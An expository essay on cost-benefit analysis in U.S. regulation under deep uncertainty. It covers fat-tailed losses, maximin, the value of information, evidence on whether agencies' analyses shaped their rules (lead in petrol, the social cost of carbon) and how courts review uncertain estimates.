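Vermeule's *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* argues that when an agency can't estimate even a range, it may have good reason to decide without having a good reason for either option, so it could rationally flip a coin. Farber would ask for more. His draft guidance in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* tells agencies to admit that they can't quantify the probability, explain why the outcome matters, summarise the credible evidence, and evaluate it by accepted scientific methods. The guidance would also cover unlikely catastrophes, provided the case for them isn't pure conjecture.

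### Losses with no finite average

The example capped the loss at $1 billion. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion, and smaller chances of losing $10 billion, $100 billion and so on without limit. If each tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely, the larger losses add less and less to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is only ten times less likely, every loss adds $10 million (1 percent of $1 billion, 0.1 percent of $10 billion and so on), and the expected loss is infinite.

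A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme results falls more slowly than exponentially. By this definition the lognormal distribution has a fat tail too, though its mean is always finite. Share prices are a familiar example. Phillips-Robins notes that between 1871 and 2021 the S&P 500 index rose by 50.3 percent in its best month and fell by 26.4 percent in its worst. If monthly changes had followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been around 16 percent and the largest fall around 15 percent.

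Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found that fat tails can arise simply because people have limited data. The argument, which he called the "dismal theorem", goes roughly like this:

1. Economists don't know how widely future living standards could vary, so they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
2. If they knew the spread exactly, they could use a normal curve for the logarithm of consumption, and disasters would be extremely rare. Because they have to estimate it, they should use a Student-t curve, which looks similar in the middle but has fat tails.
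3. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. With a standard formula and a typical degree of risk aversion, a person living on 1 percent of today's consumption values it 10,000 times as much as a person today. At 0.1 percent, it is a million times as much.
4. As consumption approaches zero, the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of a guaranteed dollar in the future is therefore infinite, however many observations the economists have.

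Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk. Weitzman avoided that conclusion by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum, which he derived from how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If they value avoiding that at 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's level, and if they value it at 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1 percent. A one-in-a-million chance of falling to 0.1 percent would double the expected value of a future dollar, if consumption otherwise stayed the same.

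The technology table would have the same problem if the expected loss were infinite. Safeguards that remove 90 percent of the loss would still leave an infinite loss, so expected value couldn't distinguish them from having no rule. An analyst can fix this by capping the loss, but the choice of policy may then depend on the cap. With a 10 percent chance of harm, safeguards beat a ban only if the average loss in the harmful case is below $9 billion.

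Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions, including that zero consumption is infinitely bad. That assumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit, which nobody believes. The theorem also requires a fat enough tail. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the expected value is infinite only if risk aversion is at least one more than an exponent that measures how quickly extreme losses become rarer. He estimated the exponent from falls in output in 188 countries since 1950 and took a value of about 3. With that value, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, whereas Weitzman had used 2.

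National disasters may be a poor guide to a global one, though, because a country in a civil war can still trade with its neighbours or receive aid, which a world whose climate or food supply has collapsed can't do. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a response to an earlier version of these objections, Weitzman agreed that the infinity is easy to remove. But the number that replaces it can be almost any size, depending on obscure choices about the tail. This sensitivity seems to be the more important point for regulators, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018), Quiggin estimates that about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less.

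Nordhaus also suggested testing whether the best policy changes as the analysis includes rarer events. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a fault line, based on the worst earthquake in a century. The analyst repeats the calculation for the worst in 1,000 years, then 10,000, and so on. If the best distance stops changing, even rarer earthquakes don't affect the choice. If it keeps growing, the agency should say so, because its answer depends on how rare an earthquake the analysis included.

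He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. A disaster that no available rule could prevent may dominate the expected loss and still be irrelevant to the choice between rules.

### When maximin makes sense

Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a bad idea for regulators but sometimes a good one. He builds on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner, who recommend it only when the decision-maker can't assign probabilities, cares little about the gains maximin gives up, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. In Sunstein's version, maximin makes most sense when one policy's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't cost too much.

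These conditions are easier to apply to two policies at a time. Moving from no rule to safeguards improves the worst result by $890 million and gives up at most $10 million, so the conditions strongly support that change. Moving from safeguards to a ban improves the worst result by only $10 million and may give up $90 million, so they don't support it. Sunstein's conditions therefore lead to the safeguards, although maximin applied mechanically leads to the ban.

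In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) uses maximin to argue for regulating AI early, and supports a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers. Strict maximin would probably favour something much closer to a ban. Tokson also cites experts who put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10 percent or more. If regulators accept a figure anywhere near that, expected value gives them a reason to act without maximin.

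Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that even ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour eliminating the worst case if that case is fairly likely, or unlikely but bad enough.

Economists have long objected that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes probabilities that, by hypothesis, the decision-maker doesn't have. A more damaging objection is that precaution can forbid every option. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious defect that the trials missed. A regulator who wants to rule out the worst case can't approve it. But thousands of people could die without the drug, so a regulator who also applies precaution to rejecting it can't reject it.

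The ban looks safe in the technology table only because the table lists no bad outcome for it. Suppose the technology might also prevent an epidemic that would otherwise cost $2 billion. The worst result of the ban is then −$2 billion, and maximin selects safeguards instead. Whoever chooses the scenarios may therefore determine the policy. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic helps, but as Phillips-Robins points out, an agency needs some idea of probability to apply it. Even a rough estimate will rule out many far-fetched scenarios.

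Maximin also cannot rank policies when the worst case remains possible under all of them. No public health measure can rule out a pandemic, for example, so an agency has to compare how much each measure reduces the chance of one.

### What waiting is worth

Instead of choosing now, the agency can do more research first. Circular A-4 recommends considering this, especially before irreversible or large upfront investments.

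Suppose the probability of harm is 10 percent and permanent safeguards are worth $80 million on average. If the agency could find out for certain whether the technology is harmful before choosing, it would leave a harmless technology alone and ban a harmful one, for an average of $90 million. The information is therefore worth $10 million. Research is most valuable when the agency has only crude policies to choose from. Without safeguards, leaving the technology alone and banning it would each be worth nothing on average, so the same information would be worth $90 million.

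Research usually takes time to settle the question. Suppose it takes one year, and that the benefits, the cost of safeguards and any harm are spread evenly over ten years. The table shows the average value, in millions of dollars, of following each policy for the first year and then acting on the answer.

| Policy in the first year | Harm stops when use stops | First year's use makes the whole loss unavoidable |
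|---|---|---|
| No rule | 81 | 0 |
| Safeguards | 89 | 89 |
| Ban | 81 | 81 |

(In the last column, once the loss is unavoidable, the agency lets people keep using the technology, since a ban would prevent nothing.)

Waiting without a rule does slightly better than permanent safeguards if the harm is reversible, but it is the worst choice in the table if the harm is irreversible. Weitzman made this argument about carbon dioxide. Fine particles and ozone leave the air quickly once emissions stop, so a government that has been too lax can correct its mistake. But about 35 percent of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air after 100 years, and about 20 percent after 1,000.

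Spending on safeguards can be irreversible too. If makers have to pay the whole $10 million at the start, the value of beginning with safeguards falls from $89 million to $80 million, slightly less than the value of a one-year ban. But each further year of the ban costs $9 million in expected benefits, so permanent safeguards are better if the research takes two years instead of one. Sunstein warns that an agency with too little information to judge a technology often can't estimate the cost of delay either.

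The figures for the ban also assume that researchers can learn whether the technology is harmful without anyone using it. If the evidence comes only from use, the agency will know no more after a year than it did at the start. It will probably then require safeguards for the remaining nine years, which gives an average value of $72 million.

A rule can itself produce the information. If the safeguards include a duty to report accidents, and the reports settle the question within a year, the average value rises from $80 million to $89 million when makers pay for the safeguards year by year. The reporting requirement is worth having if it costs less than the $9 million difference. For rare disasters, the agency would need reports of more common events, such as near misses or test failures, and would have to find out how well those events predict the disaster.

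## Testing whether the analysis informed the decision or justified it

An agency may require safeguards because its analysis favoured them, or it may have chosen the safeguards first and then asked its economists for supporting figures. The published document can look the same in both cases, so an outsider has to check dates, drafts, rejected options and how the estimates change over time.

### Five tests an outsider can apply

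| Test | Sign of influence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The analysis is older than the first document that names the chosen option | Staff may have given officials rough figures long before the formal draft |
| Alternatives | The agency priced options close to the one it chose | An agency can add options that nobody would choose |
| Review | The rule changed after economists questioned it | The changes may be trivial, or political |
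| Net benefits | The agency chose the option with the highest net benefits, or explained why not | The agency may have adjusted the estimates to fit |
| Stability | Estimates move with the evidence and stay put when the president changes | A new administration may be correcting an old error |

The test of alternatives is easy to apply, but agencies can easily evade it. Suppose the cut-off switch for home batteries has expected benefits of $122 million a year and costs $80 million, for a net benefit of $42 million. If the agency compares it only with having no rule and with banning the batteries, the switch has the highest net benefit. But suppose most fatal fires start indoors, and requiring the switch only on indoor batteries would keep $100 million of the benefits at a cost of $40 million. That version would have a net benefit of $60 million, but a reader of the analysis would not learn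 of it.

Executive Order 12866 requires an agency, after publishing a rule, to identify the substantive changes it made during OIRA's review and which of them OIRA suggested, so readers can check whether the review changed the rule. It is harder to check whether the analysis came before the decision. Agencies publish the analysis together with the proposed rule, and according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Benefit-Cost Analysis by Making It Simpler* (2016), they have often made the key decisions by then.

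### Lead in petrol

The clearest case of analysis influencing a decision is the American removal of most of the lead from petrol. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) describes the case using accounts from people who knew it well. When Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, his administration wanted to abolish a rule that made refiners reduce lead more quickly. EPA's economists later estimated the effects of tightening the limit instead. Their first results were so favourable that EPA quickly organised a more detailed analysis covering four years.

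| Effect of the tighter limit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | Over $18 billion |
| Less wear on exhausts and spark plugs, and fewer oil changes | About $3 billion |
| Less medical care and remedial teaching for children | Almost $2 billion |
| Less pollution from drivers putting leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded | About $0.6 billion |
| Cost to refiners | Under $2 billion |

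In March 1985 EPA cut the limit on lead in petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 grams starting in July and 0.1 grams starting in January 1986. Christopher DeMuth, who ran OIRA from 1981 to 1984, recalled that "a very fine piece of analysis persuaded everyone" that leaded petrol did far more harm than they had thought. The analysis also influenced the design of the rule. Refiners that removed more lead than required could sell credits to other refiners, and EPA used a model of the industry to estimate that letting them save credits for later would cut costs by another $200 million.

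The case does well on most of the tests. The economists' result went against what the administration had wanted, and the limit changed a great deal afterward. The decision also didn't depend on the largest benefit, lower blood pressure. EPA estimated net benefits of $4 billion to $20 billion, and the table still shows roughly $4 billion if lead has no effect on blood pressure.

It is less clear how much the dollar values mattered. The analysis included medical evidence as well as prices, and officials who learned what lead was doing to children might have tightened the limit without any cost-benefit calculation.

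### Other evidence of influence

Richard Morgenstern's *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997) collected 12 case studies from economists who had worked on the rules. All of them thought the analysis had improved the rule, and they identified lower costs in all 12 cases and higher benefits in five. Economists have an obvious interest in saying so, but Hahn and Tetlock find the unanimity instructive. Some of the economists added that the analysis had helped settle details, such as how strict a limit should be, but had not changed how EPA framed the problem. EPA often didn't consider whether an entirely different solution would work better.

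A 2004 EPA rule fits this pattern. EPA had to limit the harm to fish and other marine life when power plants draw in cooling water. *Why and How Independent Agencies Should Conduct Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2018) cites a study by the economist Scott Farrow, who found that EPA had considered a cheaper way to meet the standard, with potential savings of about $3 billion a year, and had chosen a much less burdensome approach. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (Graham and Noe 2026), John Graham, who ran OIRA at the time, recalls that his office worked with EPA on the rule's cost-benefit approach. This is weaker evidence than the lead case because the White House already wanted cheaper rules, and EPA may have responded either to the figures or to OIRA's insistence on them.

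In 2006, Graham and two colleagues calculated that the average ratio of benefits to costs for major rules was about 13 in the first 44 months of George W. Bush's presidency, compared with about 5 in the previous nine years. Hahn and Tetlock are sceptical because the averages omit rules whose benefits nobody had estimated in dollars, and such rules cost more than $3 billion in 2003 and 2004 alone. Some of the best ratios also came from work that the previous administration had begun. For example, a 2004 rule on diesel engines, with a ratio of about 25, followed from air quality standards that EPA had issued in 1997.

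Many rules change during OMB review. Of the 600 rules OMB reviewed in 2006, it accepted 69 percent with changes and 27 percent without changes. In late 2025, the share that changed was 87 percent. But these figures don't separate the changes economists wanted from those a political adviser wanted.

### Analyses that come too late

Sally Katzen, who ran OIRA from 1993 to 1998, has complained that agencies too often do the analysis after making the decision, according to *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016). *What's wrong with the back of the envelope?* (Carrigan and Shapiro 2017) says that supporters and opponents of cost-benefit analysis agree on this criticism. The paper argues that agencies typically compare their preferred option with doing nothing or with something unreasonably strict, and rarely with small variations on that preferred option.

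Carrigan and Shapiro also think that agencies hide weak reasoning behind detail. In their example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration estimated the cost of a rule on hazardous chemical labels and information at $2,102,747,140. Carrigan and Shapiro would prefer rough calculations for several realistic options, published well before the agency proposes a rule. Their case relies on argument and other people's research, so it doesn't show how many analyses come too late to inform the decision.

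One of their sources is law professor Wendy Wagner's study of the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which EPA issued in 2005. The rule required power plants in the eastern United States to cut sulphur dioxide by 70 percent and nitrogen oxides by 60 percent by 2015. Wagner concluded that the point of EPA's analysis was to protect the rule and "not to open it up to attack".

EPA expected the rule's quantified benefits to exceed its costs by $80 billion to $100 billion in 2015, according to *The Clean Air Interstate Rule*, a chapter in *Reforming Regulatory Impact Analysis*. Keohane found the same analysis especially open to criticism. In the ranges that Fraas and Lutter collected, even the lowest estimate of the benefits was six times the highest estimate of the costs. With a gap that large, more analysis was unlikely to change the decision to regulate. It could have helped EPA decide whether to go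 further, but only if EPA had estimated the costs of tighter limits just as carefully. Wagner's study covers one rule, and an analysis that an agency writes as advocacy can still be correct.

### Studies of many rules

Case studies can't show how common either pattern is. Hahn and Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, checked whether analyses contained basic information, while Ellig and colleagues graded them in more depth. Shapiro and Morrall (2012), in *The triumph of regulatory politics*, looked for a link between the analysis and the value of the rule. Farrow had earlier compared rules that regulators rejected with rules they adopted.

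| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Dudley | 74 EPA analyses, 1982–1999 | Checklist of basic contents | 69% gave no net benefits, and only 27% gave them for any alternative |
| Ellig | 130 major rules proposed in 2008–2013 | Scores from 0 to 5 by two trained readers | 59% came with no explanation of how the analysis affected any decision |
| Shapiro and Morrall | 109 major rules issued in 2000–2009 | Amount of information in the analysis, compared with the rule's estimated net benefits | No relationship |
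| Farrow (2000) | 69 rules proposed in 1967–1991 | Cost per life saved | Rejected rules cost only slightly more per life than adopted ones |

Some of the gaps Hahn and Dudley found are hard to excuse. In 16 of the 39 analyses where EPA had put a dollar value on at least some costs and some benefits, it didn't subtract the costs from the benefits. Hahn and Dudley saw no clear trend in quality across three presidencies. The European Commission's early record was probably worse. Hahn and Tetlock report that Andrea Renda examined 70 of its impact assessments and found a best estimate of total costs in 19 percent, compared with 65 percent of the American sample.

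In Ellig's sample, 70 percent of the rules came with a reasonably clear set of alternatives, but only 19 percent came with a wide range. For 55 percent, the agency neither showed that it had chosen the option with the highest net benefits nor explained why it had chosen another. The Department of the Interior sets limits on hunting migratory birds every year and reused the same analysis each time. Officials may have used that analysis to make the first decision, but they can't have learned anything new from it in later years.

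Ellig points out that agencies have a reason not to admit using an analysis, because a court can examine any analysis they rely on. The 59 percent may therefore include rules that the analysis did influence. Other agencies may have claimed to use an analysis they ignored. The scores measure what agencies were willing to say in public, which is only loosely related to what persuaded them.

Better evidence on timing comes from the rules that presidents cared about most. Ellig and Conover (2014), in *Presidential priorities, congressional control, and the quality of regulatory analysis*, found that rules agencies adopted in a hurry to carry out George W. Bush's homeland security policy and Barack Obama's health care policy had less thorough analyses than major rules usually do. Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall, in *Regulating at Midnight*, found that agencies also produced weaker analyses, and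 used them less, for rules they rushed out after 1 June 2008, near the end of Bush's presidency.

Both findings fit Katzen's complaint, since analysts have little reason to work hard on a decision that someone has already made. But haste alone could also explain them. Ellig cites a former government economist who said that senior managers deliberately altered the economist's estimates, and that OMB staff who objected were "told by the White House to back off".

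The party in power seems to matter less than whether Congress told the agency what to consider. In *Continuity, change, and priorities*, Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall (2013) compared rules from 2008 to 2010. They found that the analyses were low in quality on average and varied widely, with no average difference between the Bush and Obama administrations. In *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Bull and Ellig (2018) studied the same 130 rules. They found that agencies wrote more thorough analyses, and explained more fully how they had used them, when the statute named specific economic factors.

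### Political attention and net benefits

Shapiro and Morrall, who had both worked at OIRA and supported cost-benefit analysis, were disappointed to find that agencies that considered more information did not issue rules with higher net benefits. Political attention predicted net benefits better. Shapiro and Morrall counted a rule as political if it drew more public comments than the median rule, or if the agency issued it in an administration's last six months.

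Shapiro and Morrall's *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) reports that 17 of 25 rules that were political by neither measure had net benefits above the median, compared with 14 of 44 that were political by at least one. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 samples, but this was the sharpest contrast they examined, so the true gap may be smaller.

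The study takes its net benefits from the same analyses whose usefulness it tests, which is a weakness. Suppose an agency improves an analysis by finding $50 million in costs that it had overlooked, then changes the rule to save $30 million. The public is $30 million better off, but the estimated net benefits have fallen by $20 million. A researcher would record a more thorough analysis and a worse rule. The lack of a relationship is therefore weak evidence that the analysis had no influence.

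The political pattern also has more than one explanation. Officials may override economists when the public is watching, but people also comment more on expensive rules and on rules about rights or privacy, whose benefits are hard to price.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon makes a good test of stability, because the government has estimated the same quantity several times and published its assumptions. It is the money value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The table shows the central official value for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. (The values of $21.40 in 2010 and $36 in 2013 were in older dollars and applied to tons emitted earlier, which do less damage.)

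| Year | President | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per ton | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | Worldwide | 3% | $32 | First common value |
| 2013, last revised 2016 | Obama | Worldwide | 3% | $51 | Models |
| 2017 | Trump | United States | 3% and 7% | About $7 and $1 | Scope and discount rate |
| 2021 | Biden | Worldwide | 3% | $51 | Scope and discount rate |
| 2023 (EPA) | Biden | Worldwide | 2% | $190 | Models and discount rate |
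| 2025 | Trump | – | – | No value | Agencies stopped giving one |

The increase from $32 to $51 came from updated models of the climate and the economy, since the scope and the discount rate stayed the same. In 2017 agencies kept those models, but counting only damage inside the United States divided the value by about seven, and using a 7 percent discount rate divided it by about seven again. The 2021 value was calculated with the same models, but with both choices reversed.

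EPA's 2023 value combined newer research with a lower discount rate. At a 2.5 percent discount rate, the old models gave $76 and the new ones gave $120, so the newer research multiplied the value by about 1.6. The rest of the increase is a factor of about 2.4, and most of it comes from the lower discount rate.

The highest value in the table is about 190 times the lowest. Scope accounts for a factor of roughly 7, the discount rate for roughly 17, and newer models for 1.6.

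In January 2025 Trump withdrew the earlier values. In May OIRA told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gases unless a statute plainly required it. EPA's gas turbine rule of January 2026 puts no money value on greenhouse gases, particles or ozone.

The social cost of carbon therefore fails the stability test, like the fuel economy estimates that changed sign with the presidency, while the arsenic limit survived a new president and three expert reviews. But both sides had reasons for their choices about the social cost of carbon. The 2017 estimates used the two discount rates in the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which also focuses on effects in the United States. The argument for a lower discount rate was that interest rates had fallen since 2003, and the argument for counting harm to other countries was that they may then do more to cut emissions. These disagreements are about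 what the government should care about, and elections are a reasonable way to settle some of them. However, a reader can mistake a change in values for a change in the science.

Gould (2024), who worked at OIRA in 2021 and 2022, expects more conflict of this kind. Presidents of both parties have reasons to keep cost-benefit analysis, so they fight over how agencies should apply it.

The carbon value may have affected decisions less than these fights suggest. In a 2015 study, Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined major federal rules issued from 2008 onwards and found that including a value for carbon generally did not change which option ranked highest. This is probably because many of the rules also saved fuel or reduced other pollution, and those benefits were often enough to decide the result. The study came before the $190 value, which could have mattered more.

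### Influence that leaves no trace

All the studies of published rules miss the effect of analysis on rules that were never issued. Suppose an agency's staff consider 20 rules, drop eight after a rough estimate of the costs, and issue the other 12 unchanged. A researcher who studies only those 12 will find that the analysis changed nothing, although it stopped eight rules. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrence could be the most important effect of the requirement.

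A few examples are known because people involved described them. Hahn, who worked on the White House draft of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, recalled that early proposals on toxic emissions would have required controls that were infeasible or far too expensive for their benefits. The final law was milder, partly because of the economic analysis. But deterrence can also do harm, because an agency that can put a dollar value on a rule's costs but not its benefits may drop a good idea before anyone outside hears of it.

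A quality score doesn't show whether an analysis influenced a decision, since officials may act on a crude estimate or receive a polished one too late to use it. Hahn and Dudley gave high scores both to the analysis of lead, which helped change a decision, and to an analysis of ozone limits that other economists criticised sharply, partly because EPA had ignored ozone's protection against ultraviolet light. In *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, Harrington and Morgenstern found a fair number of studies that evaluated the documents, but far fewer that examined whether the analyses had led to better rules.

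An analysis can also improve a rule by limiting its scope, even when the decision to regulate was political. Suppose a president has promised to regulate home batteries. The agency will issue a rule whatever its economists find, but because OIRA will review the figures, the agency may exempt small batteries, on which the required switch costs more than it saves.

Agencies sometimes publish figures that count against their own rules. Hahn and Tetlock found that 14 of 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 had costs that exceeded their benefits on the agencies' own estimates, by a total of $2.8 billion a year. An agency that treated analysis purely as advocacy would have avoided such results. The agencies still issued the rules, perhaps because Congress required them or because officials thought the benefits they hadn't given a dollar value were large enough.

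The evidence suggests that economic analysis fairly often improves the details of a rule and occasionally changes a major decision. It probably seldom stops a rule that a president has publicly committed to. The analysis may still be worth its cost. Hahn and Tetlock estimate that analysing and reviewing a major rule costs about $720,000, or $72 million a year for 100 rules. If the analysis of lead in petrol caused the decision, even the low estimate of the decision's net benefits, $4 billion, would pay for more than 50 years of such work.

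### Whether wide ranges make justification easier

Uncertainty gives officials more freedom to choose convenient inputs. The home battery switch has a median benefit of $50 million a year, the product of four factors, and it costs $80 million. To make the rule pass on the median estimate, an analyst only has to raise each factor by 12.5 percent, because 1.125⁴ is about 1.6. When each factor is uncertain threefold, nobody can show that an extra 12.5 percent is wrong. If the evidence fixed each factor to within 5 percent, the analyst could get no higher than $61 million.

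Ellig describes a much cruder example. In 2008 Congress ordered the Department of Agriculture to inspect catfish plants. The department knew of only one salmonella outbreak in 20 years that might have come from catfish. It still estimated that inspections would prevent more cases than anyone had ever linked to catfish, because it assumed that catfish carry salmonella as often as chickens do.

Publishing a wide range can also make it harder to use the analysis as justification. If an agency's economists estimate net benefits between −$100 million and +$300 million, an official can't easily claim that the figures require the rule. The greater danger is that the agency publishes a single number despite wide uncertainty. According to Robinson, one possible reason agencies ignore parts of Circular A-4 is concern about undermining the administration's preferred policy.

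The closest thing to a test is an exception that Shapiro and Morrall found. Rules with estimated net benefits between zero and $100 million had thinner analyses than rules with larger net benefits or with net costs. Shapiro and Morrall suggest that agencies may have cut corners to get a positive result. But Circular A-4 calls for less analysis when less is at stake, which could explain part of the pattern. Their study also measured the amount of information in each analysis rather than the width of its range of estimates.

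A direct test would collect the central estimates and ranges for many rules. If agencies exploit uncertainty, central estimates of net benefits should cluster just above zero, and the cluster should be larger where the evidence is weaker. None of these studies did this, and the data would be hard to assemble because only 37 of Ellig's 130 rules came with a reasonably thorough assessment of the uncertainty about their benefits.

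## What courts require of an uncertain analysis

When an agency publishes a wide range of estimates, its opponents can dispute almost every input, and they often do so in court. American judges have treated uncertainty inconsistently. Some have let an agency assume a value of zero when scientific evidence was limited, while others have struck down a rule because the agency would not quantify something it found hard to estimate.

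### When a court can look at the numbers

Challengers cannot rely on Executive Order 12866 or Circular A-4 in court. Sunstein describes such documents as binding inside the executive branch but without the force of law.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" or exceeds the agency's powers. Challengers can use the Act to attack an analysis if a statute required the agency to consider costs, or if the agency gave the analysis as a reason for its decision. *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Cecot and Viscusi 2015), a study of 38 rulings, opens with contrasting quotations from two judges. One wrote that a serious flaw in an analysis the agency relied on "can render the rule unreasonable", while the other was "reluctant to seize upon a single apparently erroneous datum" in a complex rule.

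Suppose an agency writes that it is requiring the cut-off switch for home batteries because the expected benefits of $122 million a year exceed the $80 million cost. A manufacturer can challenge all four factors behind the $122 million. If the agency writes instead that it is acting because the fires kill people, the factors are harder to attack, but the manufacturer may argue that the agency ignored cost. EPA lost the mercury case in 2015 on that ground.

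A few statutes bar agencies from considering cost. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider it when setting national air quality standards. EPA's current leaders nevertheless argued that their predecessors should have considered cost when setting the 2024 standard for fine particles, but failed to have the standard struck down, according to ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

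### Two rulings from June 1983

NHTSA expected carmakers to meet its 1977 requirement by putting airbags in about 60 percent of new cars. By 1981, they planned to put automatic belts in 99 percent, and people could leave most of those belts unhooked. NHTSA cancelled the rule because it could no longer be confident that it would save many lives.

In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court accepted that serious uncertainty can justify dropping a rule, but held that an agency must examine the evidence and explain how it led to its choice, not just recite the words "substantial uncertainty". NHTSA had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. It had also overlooked that an automatic seat belt works until someone unhooks it, while an ordinary belt has to be fastened each time, so inertia favours use of the automatic belt. Because the case concerned a repeal, an agency must justify removing a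 rule as well as it would have to justify issuing one.

Eighteen days earlier, in *Baltimore Gas*, the Court had been much more lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no radiation at all. Nobody had built such a store, and the Commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain. The Court upheld it unanimously, reasoning that judges should be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Commission had discussed the uncertainty openly, and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same table that it expected to offset any error. (The United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from power plants, so nobody has been able to check.)

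### The asbestos ban

EPA had to meet a stricter standard when it banned most asbestos products in 1989. The Toxic Substances Control Act required "substantial evidence" for such a rule and told EPA to choose the "least burdensome" option that gave adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) found that EPA had compared only two scenarios, no further regulation and no asbestos. EPA had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had not estimated how many lives stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost.

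The court also objected that EPA counted benefits only up to 2000. A 20-year-old worker would still have been at risk for more than 30 years after that, and EPA used the uncounted lives to justify bans whose costs looked far too high. Smith wrote that unquantified benefits may "tip the balance in close cases" but are not a "trump card". EPA could have estimated many of these benefits by extending the same calculation past 2000.

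The ban on asbestos brakes came closest to surviving. Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the asbestos deaths EPA expected to prevent, at a fairly low cost per life saved. But according to a study EPA had commissioned, replacement brakes without asbestos might not work as well in cars designed for asbestos ones, and EPA had not estimated any resulting road deaths.

The court was less fair about water pipes. It compared the roughly three lives that banning asbestos pipe would save over 13 years with up to 260 cancer deaths from PVC, the plastic most likely to replace it. The 260 deaths seem to come from all PVC production, and replacing asbestos pipe would add only some of them. But EPA had not made the right comparison either.

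EPA had also revealed one of its main methods of estimating exposure only after the public hearings ended, so nobody could test it. This was a serious defect on its own, and EPA could easily have avoided it.

### Rulings that demand a number

Several of the strictest rulings concern the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must by law consider effects on efficiency, competition and the raising of capital.

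In 2004 the SEC required many mutual funds to have an independent chair and a board with at least 75 percent independent directors. It gave no cost estimate because it could not tell how funds would comply. The Regulatory Review recounts that in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that uncertainty did not excuse the SEC from estimating the effects "as best it can". The SEC could have estimated what each way of complying would cost a single fund, even if it did not know the total.

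*Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008) applied similar reasoning to benefits. NHTSA had set fuel economy standards for light trucks without giving any value to lower carbon dioxide emissions, on the grounds that published estimates varied too widely, though it had put dollar values on other uncertain effects, such as congestion and noise. The Ninth Circuit held that the value of cutting carbon was "certainly not zero". That ruling is hard to reconcile with OIRA's 2025 instruction that agencies should normally put no dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions.

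In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that let large, long-term shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot. The SEC had assumed frequent use of the rule when it described the benefits and infrequent use when it estimated the costs, which is inconsistent whatever the true frequency. The court also faulted the SEC for not choosing between conflicting studies or guessing which was right. This second requirement is much harder to meet, because financial economists disagreed about the studies too.

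In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that EPA had to consider cost when it decided whether regulating mercury from power plants was "appropriate and necessary". The majority reasoned that it is hardly rational to spend billions of dollars for a few dollars in benefits, but it didn't require EPA to put a dollar value on every effect. EPA had an analysis in which benefits far exceeded costs once it counted the benefits of reducing fine particles. The Court would not let EPA use that analysis as a defence because EPA had said it played no part in the decision. The Court left open whether such co-benefits count.

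### When a zero is acceptable

In 1983, the Supreme Court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assume that stored nuclear waste would release no radioactive material. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit rejected NHTSA's decision to assign zero value to cutting carbon emissions. The Commission had explained its assumption, which was one uncertain entry in a table that was cautious overall. NHTSA's zero reduced only the estimated benefits of stricter fuel economy standards, and the agency had counted equally uncertain effects elsewhere in its analysis. This difference explains much of the case law, but not all of it.

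In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld the economic analysis for an SEC rule on minerals from war zones in central Africa, even though the SEC put the initial cost at $3 billion to $4 billion and could not estimate the benefit. The rule was meant to reduce violence in the Congo, but there was little reliable data on this. The court held that an agency need not "measure the immeasurable". Congress had ordered the SEC to write this rule, whereas the SEC had chosen to write the mutual fund rule.

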